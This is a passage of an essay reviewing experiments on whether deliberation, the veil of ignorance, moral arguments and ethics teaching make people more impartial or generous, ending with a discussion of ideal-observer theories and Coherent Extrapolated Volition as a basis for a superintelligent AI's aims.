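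In one charity experiment, a short lesson about how differently people treat named and unnamed victims made people more even-handed but less altruistic. Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 after reading about a named hungry girl and $1.17 after reading statistics about hunger. People who read the lesson first gave $1.36 and $1.26. With the lesson, a charity that sent out one appeal of each kind would therefore raise $2.62 instead of $4.00, about a third less, and the girl's share would fall from 71% to 52%.

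### One hungry girl and millions of hungry people

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports an experiment with 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania. Each had just earned $5 for filling in a survey and then opened a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old in Mali. Others described food shortages affecting millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. Before opening the letter, some participants read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people in need than to statistics. The lesson cut gifts to Rokia by more than half and made no significant difference to gifts for the millions.

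A lesson like this may also have led readers to conclude that the researchers disapproved of giving to Rokia. To check, Small and colleagues told some people that donors react more strongly to named victims and others that donors react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, but the test was weak because it spread 99 people over four groups.

In another experiment, which had no lesson, 165 people answered either arithmetic problems or questions about their feelings, such as what they felt when they heard the word "baby", before seeing one of the two appeals. Capraro suggests using prompts like these, which don't tell people how to decide about the money. People who had done arithmetic gave Rokia $1.19, while those who had thought about feelings gave her $2.34. The statistical victims received $1.54 after arithmetic and $1.45 after the questions about feelings,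 a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no neutral group, but people in the other experiments who saw only Rokia's story gave $2.83 and $2.38, so the arithmetic probably lowered gifts to her more than the questions about feelings raised them.

Small and colleagues concluded that deliberation can weaken sympathy but can't easily produce it for people who didn't arouse it to begin with. If they are right, this is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reflection extends concern to distant strangers.

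Later researchers have struggled to find the favouritism that deliberation is supposed to remove. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, ran a preregistered replication and found that people treated named and statistical victims alike from the start. FORRT's catalogue entry on *Sympathy and callousness* lists the replication as failed and gives a confidence interval in which the kind of victim explains at most 0.3% of the variation in donations. The donations were hypothetical, so the result might differ with real money.

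The wider evidence makes that unlikely. Feldman, in a peer review of another paper, notes that a meta-analysis of 41 results found a correlation of only 0.05 between naming a victim and giving, and that correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.002. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) also failed to replicate a related finding with 2,003 people. The Pennsylvania numbers show that the amount and the distribution of giving can change independently, but they are poor evidence that deliberation usually has this effect.

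Some prompts seem to make people respond more to the number of victims. In most of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a picture of a child didn't change how much people were willing to give. But people were willing to give more to a group of children if they had first said how much they would give to one of them. They may have thought harder about the size of the group, or they may have been embarrassed to offer twenty children the same sum as one.

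Deliberation might also help victims whom people are inclined to blame. Small and colleagues describe an experiment by Linda Skitka and others in which participants decided which AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they considered responsible for their infection. Without the extra task, conservatives still helped those patients less, in line with their principles, but liberals, whose principles opposed the distinction, helped both kinds of patient equally.

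### Humans, dogs and pigs

Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, found that deliberation can make people more impartial in one respect and less impartial in another. They told some Americans to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason. In one experiment, 660 people chose which of two beings to save, on a scale where 4 meant tossing a coin and 7 meant definitely saving the human or the dog, depending on the pair. In another, 508 people said how they would divide $100 between two charities.

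| Average response | Told to use emotion | Told to use reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a human rather than a chimpanzee | 5.97 | 6.42 |
| Saving a dog rather than a pig | 6.15 | 5.23 |
| Amount for humans rather than animals | $55.20 | $72.86 |
| Amount for dogs rather than pigs | $74.36 | $63.31 |

People told to use reason favoured humans over animals more strongly, but favoured dogs over pigs less strongly. The same pattern appeared in a third experiment, which compared humans and dogs with chimpanzees, elephants and pigs.

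Caviola and Capraro explain this by distinguishing how much people like a being from how much they think it ought to matter. In the charity experiment, participants liked humans and animals about equally but thought humans should matter much more. They liked dogs far more than pigs but thought dogs should matter only slightly more. Donations followed liking more closely in the emotion group and followed beliefs about what should matter in the reason group. But participants rated the animals after dividing the money, so some may have adjusted their stated beliefs to justify their choices.

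These results suggest that deliberation made people more consistent without making them more inclusive. Someone who decides that intelligence and the capacity to suffer matter most will find little reason to prefer a dog to a pig. In the charity experiment, the pigs' share when competing with dogs rose from about $26 to $37 when people used reason. If she also believes that humans matter far more than any animal, applying that belief carefully will leave less for animals, and their share when competing with humans fell from about $45 to $27.

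The consistency is also limited. *Humans first* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports that people consider mental capacity more important when they judge animals than when they judge humans. Many participants also thought that every species should put its own members first. This rule treats every species alike, so it is impartial in the weaker sense from the lifeguard example, but it doesn't give equal weight to equal interests.

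Adults who rank humans above animals when they deliberate may have learned that ranking. In *Becoming speciesist* (Caviola and Wilks, 2025), children in two Western cultures were less likely than adults to put humans before animals. If so, telling adults to use reason may lead them to apply what their culture has taught them about animals, and people taught something else might respond differently.

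The experiments share a weakness with the early studies of time pressure, because Caviola and Capraro dropped participants who said they hadn't followed the instruction. In a supplementary study without any instruction, people who said they had relied on deliberation favoured humans more than people who said they had relied on emotion. Dropping people who relied on emotion from the group told to use reason would make reason seem to favour humans even if the instruction had no effect. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the third experiment lost only 7% of its participants and still found differences of a similar size.

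In a Polish follow-up, *The Impact of Emotional and Rational Thinking on Two Types of Speciesism*, Broncel, Trojan and colleagues (2025) asked people to divide 100 złoty between charities for humans, dogs, bears, fish and rats. As in the American study, people in the reason group favoured dogs less than those in the emotion group did, but they did not favour humans more than the emotion group did. The difference for dogs appeared when the alternative was bears or fish, but not when it was rats, which participants liked least.

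Broncel and colleagues told 248 people to use reason, then dropped 137 of them who said that something else had guided them. Only 45% of the 248 said that reason had guided them, compared with 42% of people given no such instruction. The instruction hardly changed how people said they decided, so the groups left after the exclusions may have differed mainly in the kinds of people they contained. Women also made up 82% of the sample, and they favoured humans less than men did. The study adds a little support for the finding about dogs, but the finding about humans still depends on one team's experiments.

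### Harming one person and caring about everyone

Psychologists have often said that deliberation makes people more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. If this were fully true, deliberation would by definition make people more impartial. But most of the evidence comes from dilemmas about whether to harm one person to save several, and someone could approve of the harm without caring much about strangers.

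Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, therefore divide utilitarian judgement into two components. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt someone for the greater good. Impartial beneficence is the belief that one should promote everyone's well-being equally, even at great personal sacrifice. One statement on their scale for instrumental harm is that it is right to harm an innocent person if necessary to help several others. A statement for impartial beneficence is that a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone's life in an emergency.

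Different people tend to score highly on the two components. Accepting instrumental harm is associated with mild psychopathic traits, while impartial beneficence is associated with empathy and concern for future generations. In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, people who were more willing to sacrifice one person for many were no more impartial in matters such as charitable giving. Similarly, *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality* found that people were more likely to choose the largest total benefit when it favoured their own group.

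Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019), in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, tested whether deliberation affects both components. In three experiments with 970 people, they told some participants to rely on emotion or intuition and others to rely on reason, then gave them the scale, which runs from 1 to 7. People told to use reason accepted instrumental harm more in every experiment, with average scores of 4.27 against 3.54, 4.45 against 4.00, and 4.28 against 3.82. Scores for impartial beneficence hardly differed, averaging 4.23 for people told to use reason and 4.22 for the other group across all three experiments.

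This null result is fairly precise. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so with 970 people the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.09 points. The experiments therefore rule out a change in impartial beneficence of more than about 0.2 points in either direction, whereas acceptance of harm changed by about half a point.

The effect on instrumental harm is less certain, because Rehren's meta-analysis found no significant effect across many ways of restricting deliberation. As with cooperation, people may have answered as they imagined a rational or emotional person would. If so, the null result at least shows that they didn't associate being rational with being impartial.

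The result is harder to interpret for impartiality in the narrow sense, because the statement about the leg measures how much morality can demand as well as whether strangers count equally. After thinking, someone might decide that strangers matter as much as friends, but that nobody has to give up a leg for either. Her score could stay the same even though she had become more impartial. A better measure would hold constant what participants give up and vary only who benefits, as the charity experiment with dogs and pigs did.

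### Choosing without knowing who one will be

People who are told only to reason can apply whatever principles they already hold. Another kind of experiment gives them a specific way to think. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, tested this idea in seven experiments with 6,261 people. In one dilemma, taking oxygen away from one patient would benefit nine others. One group first said what they would want if they didn't know which patient they would be, then answered the ordinary version of the dilemma. A control group answered only the ordinary version. The first group approved of moving the oxygen significantly more often. The exercise also made people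 more willing to accept harm for the greater good in a classic philosophical dilemma, to favour self-driving car policies that save more lives, and to give real money to the more effective of two charities.

A little arithmetic shows why the exercise points towards the greater good. If a person has an equal chance of being any of *N* people, and *u*ᵢ is how well person *i* does, her expected outcome is

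$$\frac{1}{N}(u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_N).$$

Her average outcome is the group's total divided by a constant, so whatever is best for her on average is also best for the group. In the oxygen case, she has a nine in ten chance of living if the hospital moves the oxygen and a one in ten chance if it doesn't. She could prefer moving it without caring about anyone else. As *Moral Decision Making* points out, Huang, Greene and Bazerman even told participants to answer the veil question "from a purely self-interested perspective".

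So the evidence about whether people are impartial comes almost entirely from their later answers to the ordinary question, when nothing requires them to treat everyone alike, rather than from their answers behind the veil. Huang, Greene and Bazerman report that neither anchoring on the earlier answer, nor thinking about probabilities, nor taking other people's perspectives in general can explain the effect on these later answers.

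The veil of ignorance can also counteract obvious self-interest. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked people during the COVID-19 pandemic whether hospitals short of ventilators should favour younger patients. Older participants normally opposed this, but most supported it after considering what they would want if they didn't know their own age. The result held in samples of 414 and 1,276 people.

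### The veil and an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023), participants played a tree-harvesting game with what appeared to be three other people. Some positions in the group were much more productive than others. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players who were already doing best. Some participants chose behind the veil, before learning their position, and the rest already knew theirs.

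In the two largest studies, with 890 and 891 people, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing the principle of helping the worst off by 2.6 and 2.2. If half of the people who knew their position had chosen that principle, about 72% and 69% of those behind the veil would have chosen it. A smaller first study gave an imprecise odds ratio of 9.3 (confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6).

People behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices. In the first study, these mentions predicted choices far better than attitudes to risk did. Since people gave their explanations after choosing, some may have used fairness to justify choices made for another reason. In another study, with 235 people, the assistant's options had the neutral labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect. Describing some players as "most disadvantaged" may have helped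 make people think of fairness.

Weidinger and colleagues then moved participants to new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the study of 890 people, some who had chosen to help the worst off would now lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The comparison is uneven, because those who had known their position had originally chosen a principle that benefited them. Many were probably acting out of self-interest and had good reason to switch. People who had chosen behind the veil also stood by one particular principle, helping the worst off, rather than by whatever they had chosen. Only 29% of those who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil kept that principle when it stopped benefiting them.

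Participants in the two sets of experiments also favoured different principles. Huang, Greene and Bazerman's participants moved towards the largest total benefit, as the economist John Harsanyi predicted people would behind a veil. Weidinger and colleagues' participants moved away from it and towards helping the worst off, as Rawls predicted. The results don't contradict each other, because lives and trees are very different things to distribute. Both principles are impartial, but not knowing one's own position isn't enough to decide between them.

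### Whether the veil builds impartiality in

Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their results support consequentialist approaches to ethics and that the veil helps people make more impartial decisions. They have good evidence that the veil helps, but their case for consequentialism is much weaker, because the equal odds already make the largest total the best choice for a selfish person. The impartiality comes from the experimenter's instructions, much as Firth's ideal observer is impartial by definition.

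Still, many people didn't dismiss the exercise as irrelevant when they returned to the ordinary dilemma, though they could have. This suggests that they already gave some weight to impartial considerations and that the veil helped them notice or apply those considerations. It doesn't show that they would have thought of the veil themselves, or that they would remain as impartial after further reflection.

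Researchers could test this by comparing the veil with an exercise that encourages partiality. Before judging the oxygen dilemma, some participants could imagine that the single patient was their own child. If this changed their later judgements as much as the veil did, the experiments would mainly show that people carry over whatever perspective they have just taken. If participants rejected the parent's perspective but kept the veil's, that would be much better evidence that they regard impartiality as a standard for their judgements. Researchers could also describe both exercises and let participants choose which to use.

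Even then, someone has to decide who might be behind the veil. In these experiments, the people a participant might turn out to be were patients, passengers, pedestrians and players in a game. A participant who has an equal chance of being any of ten patients learns to weigh all ten equally, but she has no reason to think about the pig whose organs a surgeon might use, or about people who haven't been born. The arithmetic would give them equal weight if the experimenter added them to the list, and no weight otherwise.

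## Whether moral arguments and ethical study change behaviour

The veil of ignorance gives people a new way to look at a choice, and a moral argument can also give them new facts and comparisons. The philosopher Peter Singer's best-known argument, from 1972, compares a child dying of poverty abroad with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that a passer-by should rescue the drowning child, and Singer argues that, for the same reason, people should give up luxuries to save distant children.

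### Arguments for giving

In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues analysed the choices of 975 Americans who each had a chance of winning $100. Participants decided beforehand how much of it they would give to a charity working on global poverty if they won. One group read a version of the pond argument that also explained why evolution might have led people to care more about those nearby. Another group saw a picture of a girl called Aisha and read a few lines about her. The argument group gave $41.83 on average, the Aisha group $45.51, and people who read no appeal $35.66.

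The evidence that the argument had an effect is weaker than the $6 gap suggests. Lindauer and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With the more common two-tailed test, the difference between the averages just misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.07), although a rank-based test just reaches it. The experiment was also too small to show whether Aisha's story worked better than the argument.

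Other researchers had struggled to find any argument that increased donations. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compared philosophical arguments with a story about a child whose life had improved because of donations. Schwitzgebel recalls in *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020) that stories raised donations in the team's early experiments, but ordinary arguments never did.

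Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman wondered whether they were just bad at writing arguments, so they offered a $1,000 prize, half of it for charity, to anyone who could do better. They ruled out stories, named individuals and vivid emotional content. They received about 100 entries, tested 20 of them on about 2,500 people, and took the best five to a second round. Participants had a one in ten chance of receiving $10 and chose how much of it they would donate. In the second round, people who read part of a school physics textbook gave $2.58 on average. The averages for the five arguments ranged from $3.32 to $3.98.

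The finalists needed testing on new participants because the top scores in any first round are partly luck. All five clearly led to larger gifts than the physics text, which is better evidence that an argument can increase giving than Lindauer and colleagues' experiment provides. It is much weaker evidence about typical arguments, since these five were the best of about 100. The 20 arguments in the first round produced an average gift of $2.88, but that round had no comparison group.

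Grodeck and Schoenegger (2022), in *Demanding the Morally Demanding*, gave 2,500 people in one experiment and 1,200 in another the chance to donate some or all of a £1 bonus. A short argument about global poverty raised the share of people who gave by 11 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, and raised the total donated by 52% and 43%. Adding a sentence that told readers they were morally obligated to give made no clear difference. In the second experiment, the argument appeared on the website of the charity Giving What We Can, which made it less obvious that the researchers wanted people to donate.

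In all these experiments, the comparison groups read something irrelevant or nothing. People who read the arguments also learned or were reminded that a small sum can do a lot of good. That information might have increased giving without any reasoning about duty. A stricter test would give both groups the same facts and only one group the argument. Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, still describe the evidence on rational appeals as inconclusive.

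### What the successful arguments asked of people

Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry, about trachoma, an infection that can slowly blind people. They wrote that $25 can prevent someone from going blind, that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, and that the suffering of a poor child must matter more than a thousandth as much. Suppose a reader would pay *V* to protect her own child and gives a stranger's child a fraction *w* of the weight she gives her own. She then has reason to pay the cost *c* whenever

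$$wV > c.$$

With *V* at $25,000 and *c* at $25, any *w* above 0.001 is enough. She could accept the argument, give the $25, and still care 900 times as much about her own child. So the argument can make people more altruistic while leaving them far from impartial.

Schwitzgebel, Cushman and two colleagues later tested 90 of the entries on about 9,000 people. *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) compares average gifts after arguments with and without particular features. Gifts averaged $3.76 after arguments that mentioned children and $3.26 after the rest. They averaged $3.22 after arguments that appealed to the reader's self-interest, for instance by saying that giving feels good, and $3.49 after those that didn't. Arguments that used the veil of ignorance or a similar exercise did no better than the others.

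These comparisons can mislead because a single argument often had several features. Appeals to equality ranked highest, at $3.99, but only four arguments used them. The fuller analysis in *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* found that the equal worth of persons was among the weaker predictors. Mentioning children, describing what a donation would achieve, and pointing out that a large benefit costs little all remained effective. One of the five finalists also told readers that giving would make them feel good, so an appeal to self-interest doesn't necessarily make an argument ineffective.

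Schwitzgebel drew his theory of what makes these arguments work from the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi. In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (Schwitzgebel, 2025), he contrasts the Golden Rule with Mengzi's advice to start from the concern people already feel for those nearby and extend it to those further away. Six of the 90 arguments took this approach, and they produced an average gift of $3.85, compared with $3.38 for the rest. But the six included the trachoma argument and the most successful argument in the larger study, which had many other effective features, so they might have done well for other reasons.

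### Students who studied the ethics of eating meat

A one-off choice about a possible $10 bonus is weak evidence of how people usually behave. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) examined what students buy to eat, a choice they make almost every day. The study involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. About half of the discussion groups read and debated an article against eating factory-farmed meat, and the others read and debated an article by Singer on giving to charity. Each group spent 50 minutes on its topic and could also watch an optional film. The researchers then used campus dining cards to trace 13,642 purchases by 495 of the students. Singer and Cokelet predicted that meat purchases would fall, while Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change.

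The same team ran a second study in 2019, which they describe in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023). This time all the students discussed meat, and about half of the groups also watched an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The comparison group was students who weren't taking any of the courses. The table covers purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals than snacks.

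| Share of purchases containing meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: discussed meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| 2017: discussed charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| 2019: discussed meat and saw the film | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| 2019: discussed meat without the film | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| 2019: not on the courses | 52.0% | 53.0% |

In 2017, the students who had discussed meat cut these meat purchases by about one eighth. Most of the change came from many students cutting back a little, and hardly any became vegetarian. Among the 38 frequent customers who bought the least meat afterwards, only one had clearly switched from buying meat to buying none.

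Neither study was a fully randomised experiment. In the spring of 2017, the researchers filled matched discussion groups slowly to spread students among them more or less at random, but they couldn't do this in the autumn. Still, students didn't know the topics when they enrolled, and the two groups had bought meat equally often before the class. In 2019, only 113 participating students had usable card records. Without the film, the fall in larger purchases could have been due to chance, though the fall across all purchases, from 30% to 25%, was only just statistically significant.

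Dining card records also exclude meals that students cook or buy elsewhere. In 2017 the researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and only 10% of those who used it bought a meal without meat, whichever topic they had discussed. That test was too small to rule out an effect of about six percentage points.

The reduction lasted at least several weeks and showed no sign of fading. In the 2017 data, meat made up 47% of the larger purchases in the first two weeks after the class and 45% over the whole period that followed. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe a study by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who tracked 215 students at Occidental College for an academic year after some of them heard a talk on meat, climate change and health. Meat purchases by those who heard the talk fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly the earlier level. But in a 2023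 follow-up covering three years, Jalil and colleagues reported a lasting reduction.

### People who study ethics for a living

If an hour of discussion can change what students eat, decades of studying ethics might do more. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) asked 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields about eight matters, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, vegetarianism, blood donation and charity. They checked some of the answers against direct evidence of behaviour.

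Ethicists held somewhat stricter views than the others. But an earlier draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), reports that ethicists didn't behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any issue. Philosophers were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, yet they reported eating it about as often. Schwitzgebel and Rust also found that ethicists behaved no better overall in other studies, which covered behaviour such as littering, stealing library books and being rude at conferences.

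The figures for charity in 2008 were less clear. Ethicists reported giving a larger share of their income than other philosophers did, but about the same share as professors in other fields. Four per cent of ethicists said they had given nothing, compared with 10% of other philosophers and 6% of professors in other fields. Among those who gave, the average was 3.7% of income for ethicists, 2.6% for other philosophers and 3.6% for professors in other fields.

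In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists behaved no better than other academics on most issues. Vegetarianism was the exception. Ethicists held stricter views about eating meat and reported eating less of it. Their views on other issues weren't consistently stricter, and on some they were more lenient.

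Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, present their results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning strongly influences moral behaviour. The challenge is real, but these surveys compare people who chose different careers, so they can't show how ethicists would have behaved in another field. Ethics might attract people who find it unusually hard to behave well, in which case studying it could have brought them up to average. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two other ways to reconcile the surveys with the meat studies. Professors may have changed mostly as undergraduates, or they may behave like their colleagues regardless of what they conclude in their own work.

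### Students of economics

Economics students spend much of their time studying models in which people pursue their own interests, and in several experiments they have behaved more selfishly than others. In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported that graduate students in economics put about 20% of their money into a common pool, while other participants put in about 49%. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported in 1993 that economics students defected in about 60% of their prisoner's dilemma games, compared with 39% for other students.

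Much of this gap probably exists before students start their courses. At the University of Zurich, students decide each semester whether to give small sums to two funds that help other students. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) found that business students gave less than others from the start and that further study didn't widen the gap. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) found a similar pattern among economics majors at the University of Washington, but students from other subjects gave less after taking an economics course. The course may have had no effect on the majors because they already thought the way it teaches. Daniele Girardi and colleagues compared economics students with nutrition students before and after a course and found little sign that economics made anyone more selfish.

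Self-selection explains most of the difference in selfishness between economists and other people, and the evidence that studying economics makes people selfish is mixed. Studies of ethics teaching are also inconclusive. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed two studies of honesty and two of gifts to student charities. He found no overall effect, but thought the research was too limited to support a firm conclusion.

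### Talking it over

People also hear arguments in conversation, and talking affects cooperation far more than a few extra seconds of thought do. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of social dilemma experiments found that letting players talk beforehand raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet (2010) also found a large effect, which was bigger when people talked face to face than when they wrote to each other.

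Discussion probably makes players cooperate more because they make promises and come to see themselves as a group, rather than because they reason that they have a duty to cooperate. Robyn Dawes and colleagues found in 1977 that talking about something irrelevant did little to increase cooperation. In later experiments by John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Dawes, discussion made people much more willing to give up money when their own group would benefit, but not when another group would. Talking can therefore increase cooperation while leaving people as partial to their own group as before, or more so.

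Something similar may have happened in the Riverside classrooms. At the end of the 2019 discussions, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did. The rate ranged from 5% to 79% across discussion groups. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

Conversations with language models can separate the effect of argument from that of belonging to a group. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short exchange with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's reasons, reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average for at least two months. Written appeals can't adapt to each reader. In the contest data, arguments that included specific objections and replies to them did slightly worse than the rest, perhaps because they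 introduced doubts that readers hadn't had. But someone who drops a conspiracy theory gives up a factual belief and little else, so the result doesn't show that such conversations would make people give away money.

### Changing a belief and changing a motive

An argument could increase giving by convincing people that they ought to give, or by making them care more about something they already believed. In the 2019 meat study, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. After the class, 20% of purchases by students who agreed included meat, compared with 26% of purchases by those who didn't. Even if the belief caused that whole gap, the 17-point rise in agreement would explain only about one percentage point of the nearly seven-point fall in meat purchases. For larger purchases, the same calculation explains between two and three points of a nine-point fall.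 A single survey question is a crude measure of belief, so these figures probably understate its role, but new beliefs seem unlikely to account for most of the change.

Many students may already have had doubts about eating meat, and the class may have prompted them to act on them. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some might have made a specific plan, such as choosing the vegetarian option at lunch the next day, while others might have found ham less appealing.

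The evidence is mixed on whether moral arguments increase giving by changing people's beliefs. In Lindauer and colleagues' experiment, people who read the pond argument gave about $6 more than those who read nothing and reported being more upset, but the two groups rated their moral responsibility to help poor children almost the same (3.34 versus 3.28). Grodeck and Schoenegger found that people who read their argument felt more obliged to give, so a change of belief might explain part of that argument's effect on giving.

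Ethicists seem to show the opposite pattern to the students, with stricter beliefs but much the same behaviour. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, the link between what professors thought they should do and what they reported doing was weakest for charity. Giving away a large part of one's income is much harder than skipping a meat meal, and a belief with no matching motive may have little effect when acting on it requires a large sacrifice.

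An argument can also fail to persuade people. In 2017, the students who read Singer's article on charity were no more likely than the meat group to call luxury spending unethical. When asked whether they planned to avoid such spending, they averaged −0.33 on a scale from −3 to 3, while the meat group averaged 0.04. They may have resented the criticism, or they may have realised how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts regular restaurant meals as luxuries.

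The direction of any change also depends on which arguments people hear. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer chose meat-eating as their topic partly because most philosophers who write about it favour eating less meat, so good arguments should push students the same way. They assigned no article in defence of eating meat, though the teaching assistants presented both sides. The contest accepted only arguments for giving. A skilful case for spending the money on one's own family might have lowered donations just as much, and people who think for long enough would presumably come across that case too. When arguments support different conclusions, reflection may divide people. In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, Kurschilgen (2021) had participants divide money in a situation where some could favour equality and others efficiency. Kurschilgen prompted some of them to state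 their moral opinions first, and this greater moral awareness pushed their judgements further apart.

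## What value-extrapolation proposals assume about reflection

In Kurschilgen's study, participants' moral opinions moved further apart after they thought about them. This poses a difficulty for proposals to decide what is right, or what a powerful AI should do, by asking what people would want after idealised reflection. The difficulty is greater for some proposals than for others, because some assume much more about what reflection does.

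Discussions of these proposals often conflate four claims: that reflection changes what people value, that different people's values converge, that they converge on impartial concern, and that people would be motivated to act on that concern. Each claim could be true even if the next is false.

Reflection can change a choice without changing any values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. If he knew, he would ask for box B, but he would still want the diamond. The same is true of the trader who realises that a tourist won't be back. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, reflection changes an aim. Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, he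 would be horrified by what he had wanted.

Convergence can also mean either agreement on a principle or agreement on an outcome. If reflection turned everyone into an egoist, they would all accept the same principle, but each would want the money for themselves. An AI that needs people to agree on an outcome couldn't use this agreement. People could also agree on an outcome that isn't impartial. If everyone concluded that animals matter very little, humanity's values would have converged on an outcome that is bad for animals.

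Even people who converged on impartial concern might not act on it. Ethics professors, for example, hold somewhat stricter moral views than their colleagues but behave about the same.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that calling an act right means saying that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly by approving. According to a summary by the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture everything vividly, is consistent and is otherwise normal. The observer is also impartial by definition, so the theory doesn't depend on any real person becoming impartial. But it also gives a selfish person no obvious motive to care what such an observer would approve of.

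Ideal-adviser theories start from the person's own desires instead. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. This advice can differ from what the ideal self would do. A woman's ideal self might give away half her salary but advise the actual woman to give 5%, knowing that she would resent giving half and soon stop giving altogether. If her ideal self is selfish, then on this theory it is good for her to get what she selfishly wants. Railton defines moral rightness separately, as what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally, so he includes impartiality in the definition, as Firth does.

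*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine it as fully as possible. This ties value to motivation, since people who see clearly what a value is like will at least want to be moved by it. But the definition depends on who "we" are, which Lewis lists as a question any such theory has to answer. If half of humanity would value equality after imagining it fully and the other half wouldn't, equality is a value for some groups and not for others. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes this as a recurring problem for such theories.

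Michael Smith's version requires the most of reflection. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that something is desirable in itself only if everyone whose beliefs and desires had survived all reasoned criticism would want it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains why agreement among actual people isn't enough. Suppose everyone alive happened to want only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. In another possible world, everyone might want something else, and what is right would then depend on which world one was born in. Smith therefore required every possible rational being to converge on the same desires. He also expected the desires that make up morality to be roughly impartial, such as the desire that people flourish or receive equal concern and respect.

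Smith accounts for motivation by claiming that a rational person's desires follow her beliefs about what is desirable. If she came to believe that strangers matter as much as friends, she would start to want what is good for strangers. Someone whose desires didn't change would be less than fully rational, so the theory could be true even though many people are unmoved by their moral beliefs.

*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out that if one person could be fully rational and still have no desire to act morally, Smith's account would give us reason to doubt that there are any moral facts. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, denies both that reasons for action require rational agents' desires to converge and that we should expect them to. Smith now says that his original attempt to show that rational people would converge failed.

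### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky presents his proposal as an account of what a superintelligent AI should do, not as a definition of what is right. The AI would model each living person and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act on the wishes these extrapolated people shared.

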